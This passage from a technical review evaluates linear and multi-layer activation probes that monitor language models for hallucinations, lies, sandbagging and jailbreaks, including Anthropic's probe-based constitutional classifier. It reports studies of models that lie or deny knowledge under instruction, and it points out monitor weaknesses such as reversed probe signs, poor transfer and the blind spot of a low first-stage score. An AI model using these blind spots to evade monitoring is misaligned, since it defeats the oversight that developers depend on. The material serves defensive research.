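The signal's small share of the variance explains how the subspace baselines performed. These probes first reduce one layer's activations to a few directions. Singular value decomposition (SVD) keeps the directions that vary most, so it can easily discard a signal that accounts for less than 3% of the variance. Partial least squares uses the labels, and with two classes its first direction is δ. With five directions each, SVD scored 0.795 on TruthfulQA and partial least squares scored 0.926. Over all three datasets, partial least squares scored 0.910 with two directions and 0.941 with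 five, still below the full probe. With 200 or fewer labeled examples, partial least squares with three directions beat the full probe, but with 500 or more the full probe was better.

### Larger models, and answers the model wrote itself

The pattern holds in larger models. Lee and colleagues tested LayerMix on the same three datasets with 25 models ranging from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. It matched or beat the best single layer in 72 of the 75 cases, though the gains were small. On the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, LayerMix scored 0.979, 0.970 and 0.970 on the three datasets, compared with 0.979, 0.965 and 0.969 for the best single layer.

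All these tests use paired examples, in which the dataset supplies both factual and made-up answers and the model only reads them. A monitor has to judge what a model writes, and the signal looks different there. In a pilot with 817 answers generated by Qwen2.5 7B, the mean-shift direction from paired examples had an AUROC of 0.477, slightly worse than guessing, whereas the best layer had scored 0.943 on paired examples. The mean-shift direction for generated answers was almost perpendicular to the one for paired examples (cosine similarity −0.095).

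The researchers tested only one direction here, not the whole ensemble, but averaging is unlikely to have fixed the problem, because all five probes would have learned from the same paired examples. Even between paired datasets, the directions have an average cosine similarity of only about 0.12. The similarity was 0.85 between directions from two halves of TruthfulQA with different question categories. They take this as a sign that different kinds of hallucination have different directions. Adapting a Mistral probe to a new dataset with 500 labelled examples gave a mean AUROC of only 0.703, compared with 0.931 for probes trained and tested on the same dataset.

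### A study of deception in 12 models

Combining layers has sometimes produced much larger gains in detecting deception. In *Linear Probe Accuracy Scales with Model Size and Benefits from Multi-Layer Ensembling*, Nordby, Pais and Parrack (2026) report that an ensemble of probes from several layers improved AUROC by 29% on insider trading and by 78% on harm-pressure knowledge, the Liars' Bench subset in which models deny knowing how to do something hazardous. Across 12 models from 0.5 to 176 billion parameters, probe accuracy rose by about 5% for every tenfold increase in size (correlation 0.81), or roughly 13% from the smallest model to the largest.

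The abstract specifies neither the single-layer baseline nor how the ensemble combines its probes, and both matter for interpreting the gains. Some of this can be narrowed down from the scores. The benchmark site Wizwand lists AUROCs for Nordby and colleagues of 0.953 on insider trading and 0.91 on harm-pressure knowledge. If these belong to the ensemble, the baseline depends on whether the percentages are percentage points or relative gains:

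| Test | Listed AUROC | Baseline if the gain is in points | Baseline if the gain is relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading | 0.953 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

A baseline of 0.13 would match the reversed scores that Moustafa and colleagues found on the harm-pressure denials. The models and training data differ, so the match could be a coincidence.

Averaging similar layers with equal weights can't plausibly explain even the smaller gain. Going from 0.74 to 0.953 requires the separation between lies and honest answers to grow by a factor of 2.6. Averaging K equally good layers multiplies the separation by at most √K if their errors are uncorrelated or positively correlated, so this gain would take at least seven layers with independent errors. Starting from 0.66, it would take 16. If the errors had a correlation of 0.9, averaging any number of layers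 would increase the separation by at most about 5%.

There are two more likely explanations. The baseline layer may have been much worse than the others, for example because it was fixed in advance at a depth that doesn't suit insider trading. Then much of the gain would come from including better layers, as with LayerMix and the middle layer. Or the ensemble may have learned its weights from labelled examples of the same kind of lie. That would be a different method from a plain average, and a monitor could use it only for kinds of lie that already had labelled examples.

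### Directions that rotate across layers

Nordby and colleagues find that the direction for deception rotates gradually from one layer to the next. They argue that this rotation makes single-layer probes fragile and lets ensembles succeed.

Similar rotation appears for many concepts unrelated to deception. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) studied 17 concepts in 29 models. It computed the difference between class means at every layer, divided each model's layers into regions around the peaks in class separation, and compared the direction at the start of each region with the direction at its end. The mean cosine similarity over 493 concept-model pairs was 0.285, whereas estimation noise alone would have left it at about 0.97. The measure ignores sign, so it would count a complete reversal as no rotation.

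*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) measured how quickly concept vectors change from layer to layer. For mathematical concepts in four models, the vectors at neighbouring layers had a cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.90, and the similarity decayed over about 10 or 11 layers. Pseudo-concepts, included as a control, drifted at the same rate, so the drift seems to be a property of the residual stream as a whole. Much of the drift was also the same for every concept. A linear map fitted on three quarters of the concepts predicted the other concepts' vectors four layers later with a cosine similarity of 0.79 to 0.91, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 when assuming no change.

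Rotation explains why a probe trained on layer 20 may fail on layer 30. It does not by itself explain why averaging separate probes would help. Suppose one layer simply rotates every activation, so that h′ = Rh for some rotation matrix R. A probe retrained on the new layer would learn the rotated weights w′ = Rw, and its score would be

w′·h′ = (Rw)·(Rh) = w·h

The two weight vectors could be perpendicular and still give identical scores for every text. The correlation r would then be 1, and averaging would gain nothing. An ensemble gains only if the layers' errors differ, which would show up in the correlation between the probes' scores within each class, not in the cosine similarity between their weight vectors.

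A control experiment by Henry also casts doubt on the idea that rotation makes some layers bad for probing. Directions taken just after a region of rotation did better than directions from the peak inside it in 341 of 493 cases. But they did better than directions from other layers at a similar depth in only 263, which is no better than chance. The advantage came from using later layers rather than from waiting until the direction had settled.

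Rotation does matter in practice for anyone averaging over layers. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) warns that steering directions, which researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour, can be nearly perpendicular when they come from distant layers. The average of five mutually perpendicular vectors of equal length has a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with each of them. A cross-layer ensemble avoids this problem because it applies each probe to its own layer and averages only the scores.

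### When the layers have the wrong sign

Averaging has a more serious problem when a direction changes with the model's instructions. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B true and false statements and told it either to answer honestly or to lie. For each instruction, they computed the direction from false to true statements at every layer. The two directions were nearly parallel in early layers, perpendicular in middle layers and almost opposite by the late layers. The researchers found the same pattern when the model had to describe a scene from another person's viewpoint, so this may be a general way of transforming an answer.

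Under these conditions, a truth probe trained only on honest prompts could work in the early layers of a lying model and give reversed scores in the late ones. If three probes have separations of 1.5, 0 and −1.5, their average has a separation of zero. This can happen even when the probes' errors are uncorrelated. Adding more layers helps only if most of their probes have the right sign.

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) produced such a reversal in a controlled game. A system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should tell the truth to an ally and the opposite to a rival. In conversations with the ally, the true bit and the correct move are always the same, so a probe trained only on these conversations could learn either one. In conversations with a rival, the two are opposites. In a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to lie to every rival, a final-layer probe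 trained on ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival ones. Probes trained the same way on some earlier layers ranked the rival conversations perfectly.

When Jayabahu trained the final-layer probe on conversations with both allies and rivals, the AUROC rose from 0.006 to 1.000 on the same test activations. The second probe had labelled rival conversations and twice as many training examples. The bit also appeared in the prompt, so the probe may have detected a retained copy of it. Still, the result shows that labels from the target setting can correct a reversal without adding layers.

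The harm-pressure denials look like a harder case for averaging, because Moustafa and colleagues found the reversal at both depths they tested in Mistral Small 3.1. If five layers each have an AUROC of 0.13, then by the formula their averaged score would have an AUROC of 0.12 for r = 0.9 and 0.04 for r = 0.3. The average does worse than a single layer because averaging cancels noise but keeps the reversed signal the layers share. The strength of the reversal varies between models. In Gemma 2 27B, a logistic regression at 66% depth, trained on a broader set of lies, had an AUROC of 0.35.

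If the baseline for Nordby and colleagues was 0.51 instead, the probes' directions would carry almost no usable signal at each layer, and averaging would help little. Even an average over 80 such layers with independent errors would only reach about 0.60. A plain average could reach 0.91 if the baseline came from one bad layer and most of the others ranked the denials correctly, but the Mistral results show no such layers at the two depths tested.

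A second classifier that learns a weight for each layer can give a reversed layer a negative weight, and a probe trained directly on the denials can find a new direction. Moustafa and colleagues trained a single-layer probe on half of the subset, with the follow-up question added, and it scored at least 0.94, above the 0.91 listed for the ensemble.

The same is true of insider trading. Yoo and Skapars trained probes on other data and tested them on the version of the scenario in which the model writes a report to its manager, where the AUROC was 0.706. A probe trained on labelled examples of that scenario scored 0.950 in cross-validation, an improvement about as large as the one reported for the ensemble. On sandbagging, using labels from the target raised the AUROC from 0.606 to 0.869. Gains of this size therefore don't require several layers, though this doesn't prove that the 12-model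 study fitted its ensemble to the target data. *Did you lie?* (2026), a study of lie detectors, reports label noise in the harm-pressure setting, so a difference such as 0.91 against 0.94 may not mean much there.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, come closest to an independent test of learned combinations on Liars' Bench. They trained small neural networks to detect lies that four models of 24 to 72 billion parameters told when instructed to. They first gave the networks the text and a summary of the model's word probabilities, then added the model's hidden layers one at a time, starting nearest the output. The first hidden layer raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less, except for Mistral, where detection kept improving with more layers.

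These networks did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With all the layers and the most data, the mean AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new ones. For harm-pressure choice, in which a model picks a wrong answer to a hazardous question, the AUROC was highest when the networks had no hidden layers and declined modestly as Goyal and colleagues added them. They suspect that the extra activations let the networks specialise in the lies they were trained on.

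## Training a second classifier on the layers' outputs: recursive feature machines

Stacking learns a weight for each layer from labelled examples, unlike an average such as LayerMix. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) built stacked detectors for hallucinations, harmful requests, toxicity and false statements. They also tried a nonlinear method, the recursive feature machine (RFM), in place of the usual linear probes, so any improvement could come from the extra layers or from the RFM.

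The journal Science published a later version, *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, in February 2026. The directions that detect a concept can also steer a model. Finding them took fewer than 500 training samples and under a minute on one graphics processor, according to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026).

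### From every layer to one score

The detector takes the last token's activation at each of the model's L layers and combines them in five steps:

1. Train a separate predictor of the label on each layer.
2. From each predictor, extract m directions that matter most for its output. These are the concept vectors, each of length 1.
3. Project the layer's activation onto its concept vectors, which gives m numbers.
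4. Join the numbers from all layers into one vector of length L × m.
5. Train a second classifier to predict the label from this vector.

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each layer's activation has 4,096 numbers. Concatenating the activations would give the second classifier 131,072 inputs, while this procedure with m = 2 gives it 64. If the predictors are linear and there are two classes, each predictor has only one concept vector, which is its weight vector scaled to length 1, and the procedure is ordinary stacking.

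### How a recursive feature machine finds directions

An RFM starts with kernel ridge regression, which predicts the label of a new activation z from its similarity to the n training activations x₁, …, xₙ:

f(z) = α₁K(z, x₁) + … + αₙK(z, xₙ), where K(z, x) = exp(−√((z − x)ᵀM(z − x)) / B)

The similarity K is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows, at a rate set by the bandwidth B. The matrix M determines how much each direction counts towards the distance. M starts as the identity matrix, which gives ordinary distance. The coefficients have an exact solution, α = (G + μI)⁻¹y, where G holds the similarities between all pairs of training activations, y holds the labels and μ sets the penalty on large coefficients.

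The next step measures which directions the prediction depends on. At each training activation, the gradient ∇f points the way in which the prediction rises fastest. The average gradient outer product is

M = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

For any direction u of length 1, uᵀMu is the average squared rate at which the prediction changes along u. The RFM puts M back into the similarity formula, so that differences in useful directions count for more, and fits the regression again. Beaglehole and colleagues repeat this eight times per layer for most tasks. The concept vectors are the top m eigenvectors of the final M. The prediction is most sensitive to changes along the first eigenvector. Among directions perpendicular to the first, it is most sensitive to changes along the second, and so on.

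For a linear predictor f(x) = w·x, the gradient is w everywhere, so M = wwᵀ and only one direction is useful. Suppose instead that x₁ and x₂ are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label depends on whether they have the same sign. A predictor that learned f = x₁x₂ would have the gradient (x₂, x₁), and averaging the gradient's outer product with itself over the four possible cases gives the 2 × 2 identity matrix. Both directions therefore matter equally. An RFM could find them, but a linear probe would not, because neither number correlates with the label on its own.

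But projecting onto a concept vector is a linear operation, so if the second classifier is also linear, the complete detector is still a weighted sum of activations and cannot solve the two-sign example. The RFM only helps to choose the directions, so the second classifier must be nonlinear for the detector to be nonlinear.

### Hallucinations in Llama 3.1 8B

In the 2025 version, the team tested detectors on four hallucination tasks. HaluEval contains correct and made-up answers to questions. A harder variant takes the concept vectors from question answering and applies them to responses to general queries. On FAVA, detectors judge whether a passage contains at least one hallucination. On HaluEval-Wild, they sort users' messages into six categories of hallucination-inducing queries.

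Most of the scores are F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall. Unlike AUROC, F1 depends on the threshold.

| Probe on each layer | Second classifier | HaluEval, F1 | General queries, F1 | FAVA, F1 | HaluEval-Wild, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFM | RFM | 0.939 | 0.720 | 0.652 | 64.5% |
| RFM | Linear | 0.938 | 0.721 | 0.652 | 63.7% |
| Linear | RFM | 0.930 | 0.713 | 0.617 | 66.7% |
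| Linear | Linear | 0.931 | 0.711 | 0.620 | 63.7% |
| Logistic | Logistic | 0.934 | 0.638 | 0.355 | 66.7% |
| RFM | None, best layer | 0.917 | 0.669 | 0.614 | 70.2% |
| Linear | None, best layer | 0.922 | 0.617 | 0.603 | 68.6% |
| Logistic | None, best layer | 0.927 | 0.244 | 0.235 | 67.9% |

On HaluEval, the best combination has an F1 score of 0.939, against 0.927 for the best single layer. Accuracy rises from 92.8% to 93.8%, which removes about one error in seven. The margins of error are around 0.002, so the gain is probably real.

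On HaluEval-Wild, all three single-layer probes beat all five combinations, but the margins of error are 5 to 9 percentage points. Each test set has only 50 queries, so an accuracy near 70% would have a standard deviation of 6.5 points from chance alone. The researchers reduced this noise by averaging over 20 random splits, but the splits reuse the same 600 queries. A lead of 3.5 points is therefore weak evidence for using a single layer. Two pairs of different methods on HaluEval-Wild also have identical scores and margins of error, as does one pair on FAVA, which suggests copying mistakes.

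GPT-4o had an F1 of only 0.661 when asked directly whether the HaluEval answers were factual. But it was asked a yes-or-no question without any examples, whereas the probes were trained on thousands of examples. The comparison therefore doesn't establish how a probe would do against a well-prompted black-box monitor.

### A large gain with labels from the new task

The most striking improvement is on general queries, where stacking raises the F1 of logistic regression from 0.244 to 0.638. Only the concept vectors transfer to this task, however. The second classifier trains on validation data, which for this task are half of the general-query set, about 2,250 labelled examples. The stacked detector therefore learns from the target task before the test, so the improvement is not clear evidence that several layers together transfer to new data much better than one. The ensemble of Nordby and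 colleagues may also have learned from its target task before the test.

The scores also suggest that the single-layer probe did poorly mainly because it flagged far too few texts. Its F1 of 0.244 and accuracy of 71.0% mean that it correctly flagged about 4.7% of all texts. The double RFM correctly flagged 21%, so at least that share of the texts must contain hallucinations, and the single-layer probe caught at most 22% of them. The true share is probably about a third, because another method that flagged almost nothing had an accuracy of 67%. If so, most of the single-layer probe's alarms were correct.

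This would happen if the threshold were too high for the new data, and fixing that requires a few labels from the target task but no extra layers. A fair comparison would use a single-layer probe with its threshold reset on the same 2,250 examples. LAT, an older method by Zou and colleagues, scores 0.629 on this task with one layer, almost as high as the stacked logistic regressions.

The logistic probes were also at a disadvantage because Beaglehole and colleagues left logistic regression at its software defaults but tuned the penalties for linear regression and the RFM. A single-layer linear regression scored 0.617 on the same task, so the logistic score of 0.244 mostly reflects a poorly set up probe.

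### More layers or a better probe?

The table separates the effect of combining layers from the effect of using RFMs. With linear regression throughout, combining the layers adds 0.009 on HaluEval, 0.094 on general queries and 0.017 on FAVA. Then replacing only the linear layer probes with RFMs adds a further 0.007, 0.010 and 0.032, respectively. FAVA has 100 test passages per split and margins of error around 0.05, so neither gain there is strong evidence of an improvement.

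Making the second classifier nonlinear does not help on these three tasks. With linear layer probes, replacing linear regression with an RFM changes F1 by at most 0.003. The two best designs on HaluEval are also practically tied, although one of them is a weighted sum of activations. Any benefit from the RFM here seems to come from finding better directions rather than from combining them nonlinearly.

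The team stresses that the winning detector on every hallucination task included an RFM. But four of the eight designs in the table include an RFM, so even if the method made no difference, the winner on any given task would have about a 50% chance of including one.

### Harmful requests, toxicity and false statements

For the remaining three benchmarks, the researchers used Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 2 9B. AgentHarm contains harmful and harmless tasks for AI agents, ToxicChat contains messages from users, and TruthGen contains true and false statements. These are the F1 scores with a linear second classifier, or none:

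| Benchmark | Model | Linear, one layer | RFM, one layer | Linear, all layers | RFM, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | Llama 8B | 0.783 | 0.814 | 0.798 | 0.815 |
| AgentHarm | Llama 70B | 0.669 | 0.850 | 0.825 | 0.847 |
| AgentHarm | Gemma 9B | 0.684 | 0.736 | 0.725 | 0.788 |
| ToxicChat | Llama 8B | 0.648 | 0.566 | 0.687 | 0.645 |
| ToxicChat | Llama 70B | 0.734 | 0.686 | 0.754 | 0.733 |
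| ToxicChat | Gemma 9B | 0.672 | 0.627 | 0.710 | 0.705 |
| TruthGen | Llama 8B | 0.887 | 0.881 | 0.884 | 0.890 |
| TruthGen | Llama 70B | 0.907 | 0.909 | 0.906 | 0.905 |
| TruthGen | Gemma 9B | 0.871 | 0.881 | 0.885 | 0.888 |

On AgentHarm, using a nonlinear probe matters more than combining layers. In both Llama models, a single-layer RFM does as well as RFMs on all the layers combined, and better than linear probes on all the layers combined. Only Gemma gains clearly from both the nonlinear probe and combining layers.

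The opposite is true on ToxicChat, where RFMs do worse than linear regression in all three models, with one layer or with all of them. Combining layers helps every time. These gains are the study's best evidence for stacking, because the concept vectors and the second classifier both learn from ToxicChat's own training data, so the stacked detector has no special access to a new task. It is fitted to the second portion of the labels in addition to the first, which may account for some of the gain. In the smaller Llama, a nonlinear second classifier on linear probes raises F1 further, from 0.687 to 0.729. ToxicChat-T5-Large, a model trained specifically for this benchmark, reaches 0.772.

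The designs score almost the same on TruthGen. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, all four scores are within 0.004 of each other, which is less than the standard error of about 0.01.

### Fitting the labels twice

Stacking can fail if the layer probes and the second classifier are trained on the same small set of examples. A linear probe can usually separate a few dozen examples perfectly, even on a layer with little useful information. Probes on weak layers then look as accurate as probes on strong ones, so the second classifier can't learn which will be accurate on new data.

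AgentHarm comes close to this case. Beaglehole and colleagues used its small validation set for both training and validation. The set probably has 64 prompts, the smallest number of training examples they mention. For Llama 8B, the second classifier in the double RFM has 32 × 2 = 64 inputs, about one per prompt. The double RFM's F1 was 0.689, compared with 0.814 for an RFM on the best single layer. A linear second classifier with only one input per layer scored 0.815, about the same as the single-layer RFM. In the other two models, the double RFM scored only slightly below the single-layer RFM, by less than 0.02.

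Fitting the second classifier on separate data avoids the false impression of accuracy but uses up labeled examples. For TruthGen, the researchers trained the layer probes on 2,000 statements and set aside another 1,500. For HaluEval-Wild, they had only 250 queries for the second fit. That dataset has six categories, and the double RFM takes a concept vector for each category from every layer, so its second classifier had 192 inputs and only 250 examples to learn from. This may be why the single-layer probes did better on HaluEval-Wild.

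Cross-fitting makes better use of a small set of labelled examples. It divides them into, say, five parts and scores each part with probes trained on the other four. The second classifier can then learn from every example without using scores from a probe that was trained on that example. Each layer's probe has to be trained five times, plus once more on all the data for the final detector, but this takes little compute for linear probes once the activations are stored.

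## One linear probe over all layers: Anthropic's jailbreak classifier

With enough labelled examples, a developer can fit one linear probe to the activations of every layer at once, instead of a separate probe for each layer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses such a probe to catch jailbreaks aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models write the many labelled examples this needs, following a "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic calls the classifiers it trains on such data Constitutional Classifiers. The early ones were all language models that judge text, and Cunningham and colleagues added the probe in January 2026.

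### A score at every token from one label per exchange

The probe has to score a response while Claude is still writing it, so the system can stop a harmful answer partway through. But each training label covers a whole exchange (prompt and response) and doesn't show where the harmful part begins.

At token t of a model with L layers, the probe's logit is

zₜ = w·(hₜ(1); hₜ(2); …; hₜ(L)) + b

In training, Cunningham and colleagues replace each logit with its mean over the last 16 tokens:

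mₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Averaging the logits over a window of tokens stops a single odd token from raising an alarm. If one token has a logit of 10 and the fifteen before it have −4, the mean is −3.1, which corresponds to a 4% probability of harm instead of nearly 100%. Averaging also dilutes a short harmful passage, so the window can't be too long. Of the window sizes Anthropic tried, those around 16 let the fewest attacks through.

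They also weight the positions in the loss, the quantity that training minimises. At each position, the loss is −log σ(mₜ) if the exchange is harmful and −log(1 − σ(mₜ)) if it is harmless. The total is a weighted sum over positions, with weights

gₜ = e^(mₜ/τ) / Σₛ e^(mₛ/τ)

They set τ to 1. A much smaller τ would put nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring positions, and a very large one would weight all positions equally.

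Softmax weighting suits streaming because it barely penalizes the probe for scoring a harmless opening as harmless when the exchange later turns harmful. If two exchanges share a harmless opening and only one turns harmful, training with equal weights pushes the scores on that opening up for one exchange and down for the other. The best compromise is to give the harmless text a 50% probability of harm. If the first 90 positions of the harmful exchange have a mean logit of −4 and the next 10 have a mean logit of 2, softmax weighting gives the opening only 2% of the total weight, compared with 90% under equal weighting.

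In a harmless exchange, the same rule penalises false alarms. If 99 positions have a mean logit of −4 and one has 2, that one position gets 80% of the weight. This fits how the system is used, since one alarm at any point stops the response. Weighting positions by the absolute value of the logit would work less well, because it would penalise confident "harmless" scores on text that comes before the harm.

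Smoothing and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and the two together worked best. Cunningham and colleagues also tried using the highest score so far as the prediction at each position. This imitates streaming more directly, but only the top-scoring position provides a training signal. This method let more attacks through, even when they phased it in gradually.

In use, an exponential moving average replaces the sliding window:

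eₜ = a·zₜ + (1 − a)·eₜ₋₁

The system only has to store the previous value, whereas a 16-token window needs the last 16 logits. A token k steps back has weight a(1 − a)^k, which shrinks gradually as k grows. With a = 2/17, for example, the average age of the evidence is 7.5 tokens, the same as for a 16-token window.

### Fewer layers let more attacks through

In their main test, Cunningham and colleagues applied a probe on all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4 to about 7,000 exchanges. In these exchanges, human red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, had tried to get information about such weapons. None of these red-teamers had contributed exchanges to the training data. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that the probe would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They counted an attack as successful if a language model judged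 the response harmful and the probe never raised an alarm.

When the probe used all the layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. Probes on every second or every fourth layer did worse, although the paper shows their results only in a chart. If the 1.4% is a share of all 7,000 exchanges, roughly 100 attacks succeeded, and chance alone would give a standard error of about 0.14 percentage points. The real uncertainty is probably larger, since red-teamers tend to reuse an attack that works. The true success rate could also be higher than 1.4%, because an alarm near the end of a response counts as a successful defence even if the user has already seen most of the answer.

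Skipping every second layer matters even though neighbouring layers have very similar activations. As in the earlier three-layer example, the all-layer probe can give each layer's contribution to the residual stream its own weights. A probe on every second layer has to apply the same weights to two successive contributions, and a probe on every fourth layer to four. If layer 11 adds a useful signal and layer 12 removes it, a probe on the even-numbered layers misses it completely. Such short-lived signals could explain the improvement from using more layers, but the ablation does not test this.

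The ablation also doesn't compare a probe on one well-chosen layer with a probe on all layers, which is the comparison that matters most for choosing between designs. Even the probe on every fourth layer covers the full depth of the model.

The result still contrasts with that of Lee and colleagues, whose probe on three concatenated layers did worse than a probe on the middle layer alone. They had a few thousand examples, so the probe may well have overfitted. Cunningham and colleagues used about a quarter of their exchange data and found that more didn't improve the probe, which suggests they had enough to fit all the weights. Concatenation may need far more data than most academic studies of probes have.

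### What the extra layers cost

A linear probe needs one multiplication and one addition per weight. Cunningham and colleagues work out the cost for Google's Gemma 3 27B, for which they give 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation:

2 × 46 × 4,096 = 376,832 operations per token

A separate text classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 2 × 4 billion = 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many as the probe over all layers. A probe on one layer would need only 8,192, but the difference between the two probes is negligible next to the classifier's 8 billion. Even if the monitored model had twice as many layers, the ratio would still be above 10,000.

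Storage is a bigger problem during training. At two bytes per number, the activations of all 46 layers take up about 377 kilobytes per token, or 7.5 gigabytes for an exchange of 20,000 tokens, the longest in the test. Cunningham and colleagues found that moving stored activations in and out of the processors' fast memory took far longer than computing them again, so they recompute them in the training loop and train several versions of the probe on them at the same time. A deployed probe avoids this problem because its logit is a sum over layers, so the system can add each layer's part as the model computes it, without storing the long vector.

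### Why the probe and a text classifier work well together

On the red-team exchanges, the probe missed fewer attacks than a very small text classifier and almost matched a larger one that Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests. WildChat consists mostly of everyday conversation, so setting the threshold to refuse 0.1% of it does little to prevent refusals of innocent chemistry questions. The Apollo deception probe had a similar weakness, because its developers also set its threshold on unrelated chat.

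Cunningham and colleagues then averaged the logits of pairs of classifiers:

z = α·z_probe + (1 − α)·z_text

The probe and the Haiku classifier together did much better than either alone. They also beat a pair of text classifiers, which takes more compute to run. The researchers used the test exchanges to choose the weight α that minimised successful attacks, which makes the result look better than it is, but weighting the probe and Haiku classifier equally worked almost as well.

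The likely reason is that the probe and the text classifier make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues ranked the jailbreak attempts by each classifier's score. The probe's ranking correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than the two text classifiers' rankings did with each other, even though the probe was trained on the scores of another text classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. They used only attacks, so the correlation they measured is close to the within-class correlation r, which determines how much averaging the scores can help.

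A made-up example shows how much correlation can matter at a strict threshold. Suppose each detector separates attacks from harmless exchanges by 5 standard deviations and the scores follow normal distributions. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold is 3.09 standard deviations above the harmless mean, and a detector with separation D misses a share Φ(3.09 − D) of attacks:

| Detector | Separation | Attacks missed |
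|---|---|---|
| One detector | 5.00 | 2.8% |
| Average of two, r = 0.8 | 5.27 | 1.5% |
| Average of two, r = 0.4 | 5.98 | 0.2% |

The AUROC would be above 0.999 in all three cases, so it would barely differ between them. The example also shows why adding a second kind of monitor can help more than adding a neighbouring layer, which is likely to make much the same errors.

### The system on real traffic

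Anthropic built a two-stage system for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe scores every exchange, and if the score is above a threshold, a text classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5 scores it too. The final logit is 0.55 times the probe's plus 0.45 times the text classifier's. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic for a month in a shadow deployment, a trial alongside the live service. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05%, or about one in 110 escalated exchanges.

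They compare the system with three earlier ones that had no probe:

| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and responses | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One text classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
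| Probe, then probe plus text classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest benefit is the saving in compute. In the earlier two-stage system, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the larger one and escalated about 10% of traffic. Screening an exchange therefore took, on average, 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of running the larger classifier. The probe adds almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic, so the average falls to 0.055, which agrees with the reported eightfold saving. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026), the new system would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, whereas the original classifiers added 23.7% for the model they guarded.

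The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, each at least half as detailed as those of an unprotected model. Red-teamers found one such attack on the new system in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. The attack took 30 hours to develop, and no attack worked on all eight questions. But the counts are very small. If the new system were only as robust as the earlier two-stage system, red-teamers would have had a 48% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. If it were only as robust as the system with separate classifiers, the chance would have been 12%. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed some of the questions and rewards between tests.

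The new system refused slightly more traffic than the two systems before it. This could be related to the probe's false alarms on scientific requests, although the traffic came from different periods. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals from the original classifiers' rate of 0.38%. Compared with the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own version of that design, the drop is about a third.

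### Earlier experiments with a cheap monitor

In an earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested whether a monitor could reuse Claude's computations. They trained detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them about biological weapons. The detectors classified only the prompt, and the models came from the Claude 3 Sonnet family.

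All the probes in this study used one layer. They differed in how they treated tokens:

- The mean probe averaged the activations over the whole prompt.
- The moving-average probe had the same weights but scored each token, smoothed the scores and took the highest.
- The suffix probe used the last token of an added question about whether the text contained harmful biological information.

The researchers scored the probes and text classifiers with a version of AUROC that covers false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale, which gives low rates more weight. The mean probe did worse than the smallest text classifier, which used 0.6% as much compute as the main model. The other two probes did better than a classifier that used 2% as much and worse than one that used 9%.

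In early experiments, linear probes performed well right up to the last layer. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore tried retraining only the end of the model as a classifier, leaving the original intact for normal use. Retraining a single layer worked about as well as a separate classifier that used a quarter as much compute as the main model. Any gain from retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead was smaller than the variation between training runs.

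This doesn't necessarily contradict the later finding that more layers help, because the experiments varied different things. Retraining 16 layers instead of one gives the classifier more computation, but it still starts from the activations at a single depth. The all-layer probe gets activations from every depth but can only add them up with fixed weights. A retrained layer can combine information nonlinearly and copy it between tokens, so it may not need the simpler forms in which earlier layers hold the same information. This is only one possible explanation, because the models, data and measures also differed.

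Choosing a design by its loss on familiar data can be misleading. In the 2025 study, the partly retrained classifiers had much higher validation losses than fully trained ones that did equally well on the test prompts, which included unseen jailbreaks. The researchers suggest that the partly retrained classifiers generalised better because they drew on a larger model.

They also found that a first stage that needs little compute could cut total compute by more than a factor of ten without a significant loss in performance. Sometimes the two stages together did slightly better than the strongest classifier alone, even without averaging their scores. They again attributed this to the errors not being closely correlated, so the first stage could remove some false alarms that the stronger classifier would have raised.

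None of these tests involved attackers targeting the probes. An attack that keeps the probe's score low never reaches the second classifier. Anthropic argues that a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its output. But the 2025 study notes that the probe could be less robust than a separate classifier because it is part of the model under attack. The later red-teaming tested the complete two-stage system, so it doesn't show how hard the probe alone is to fool.

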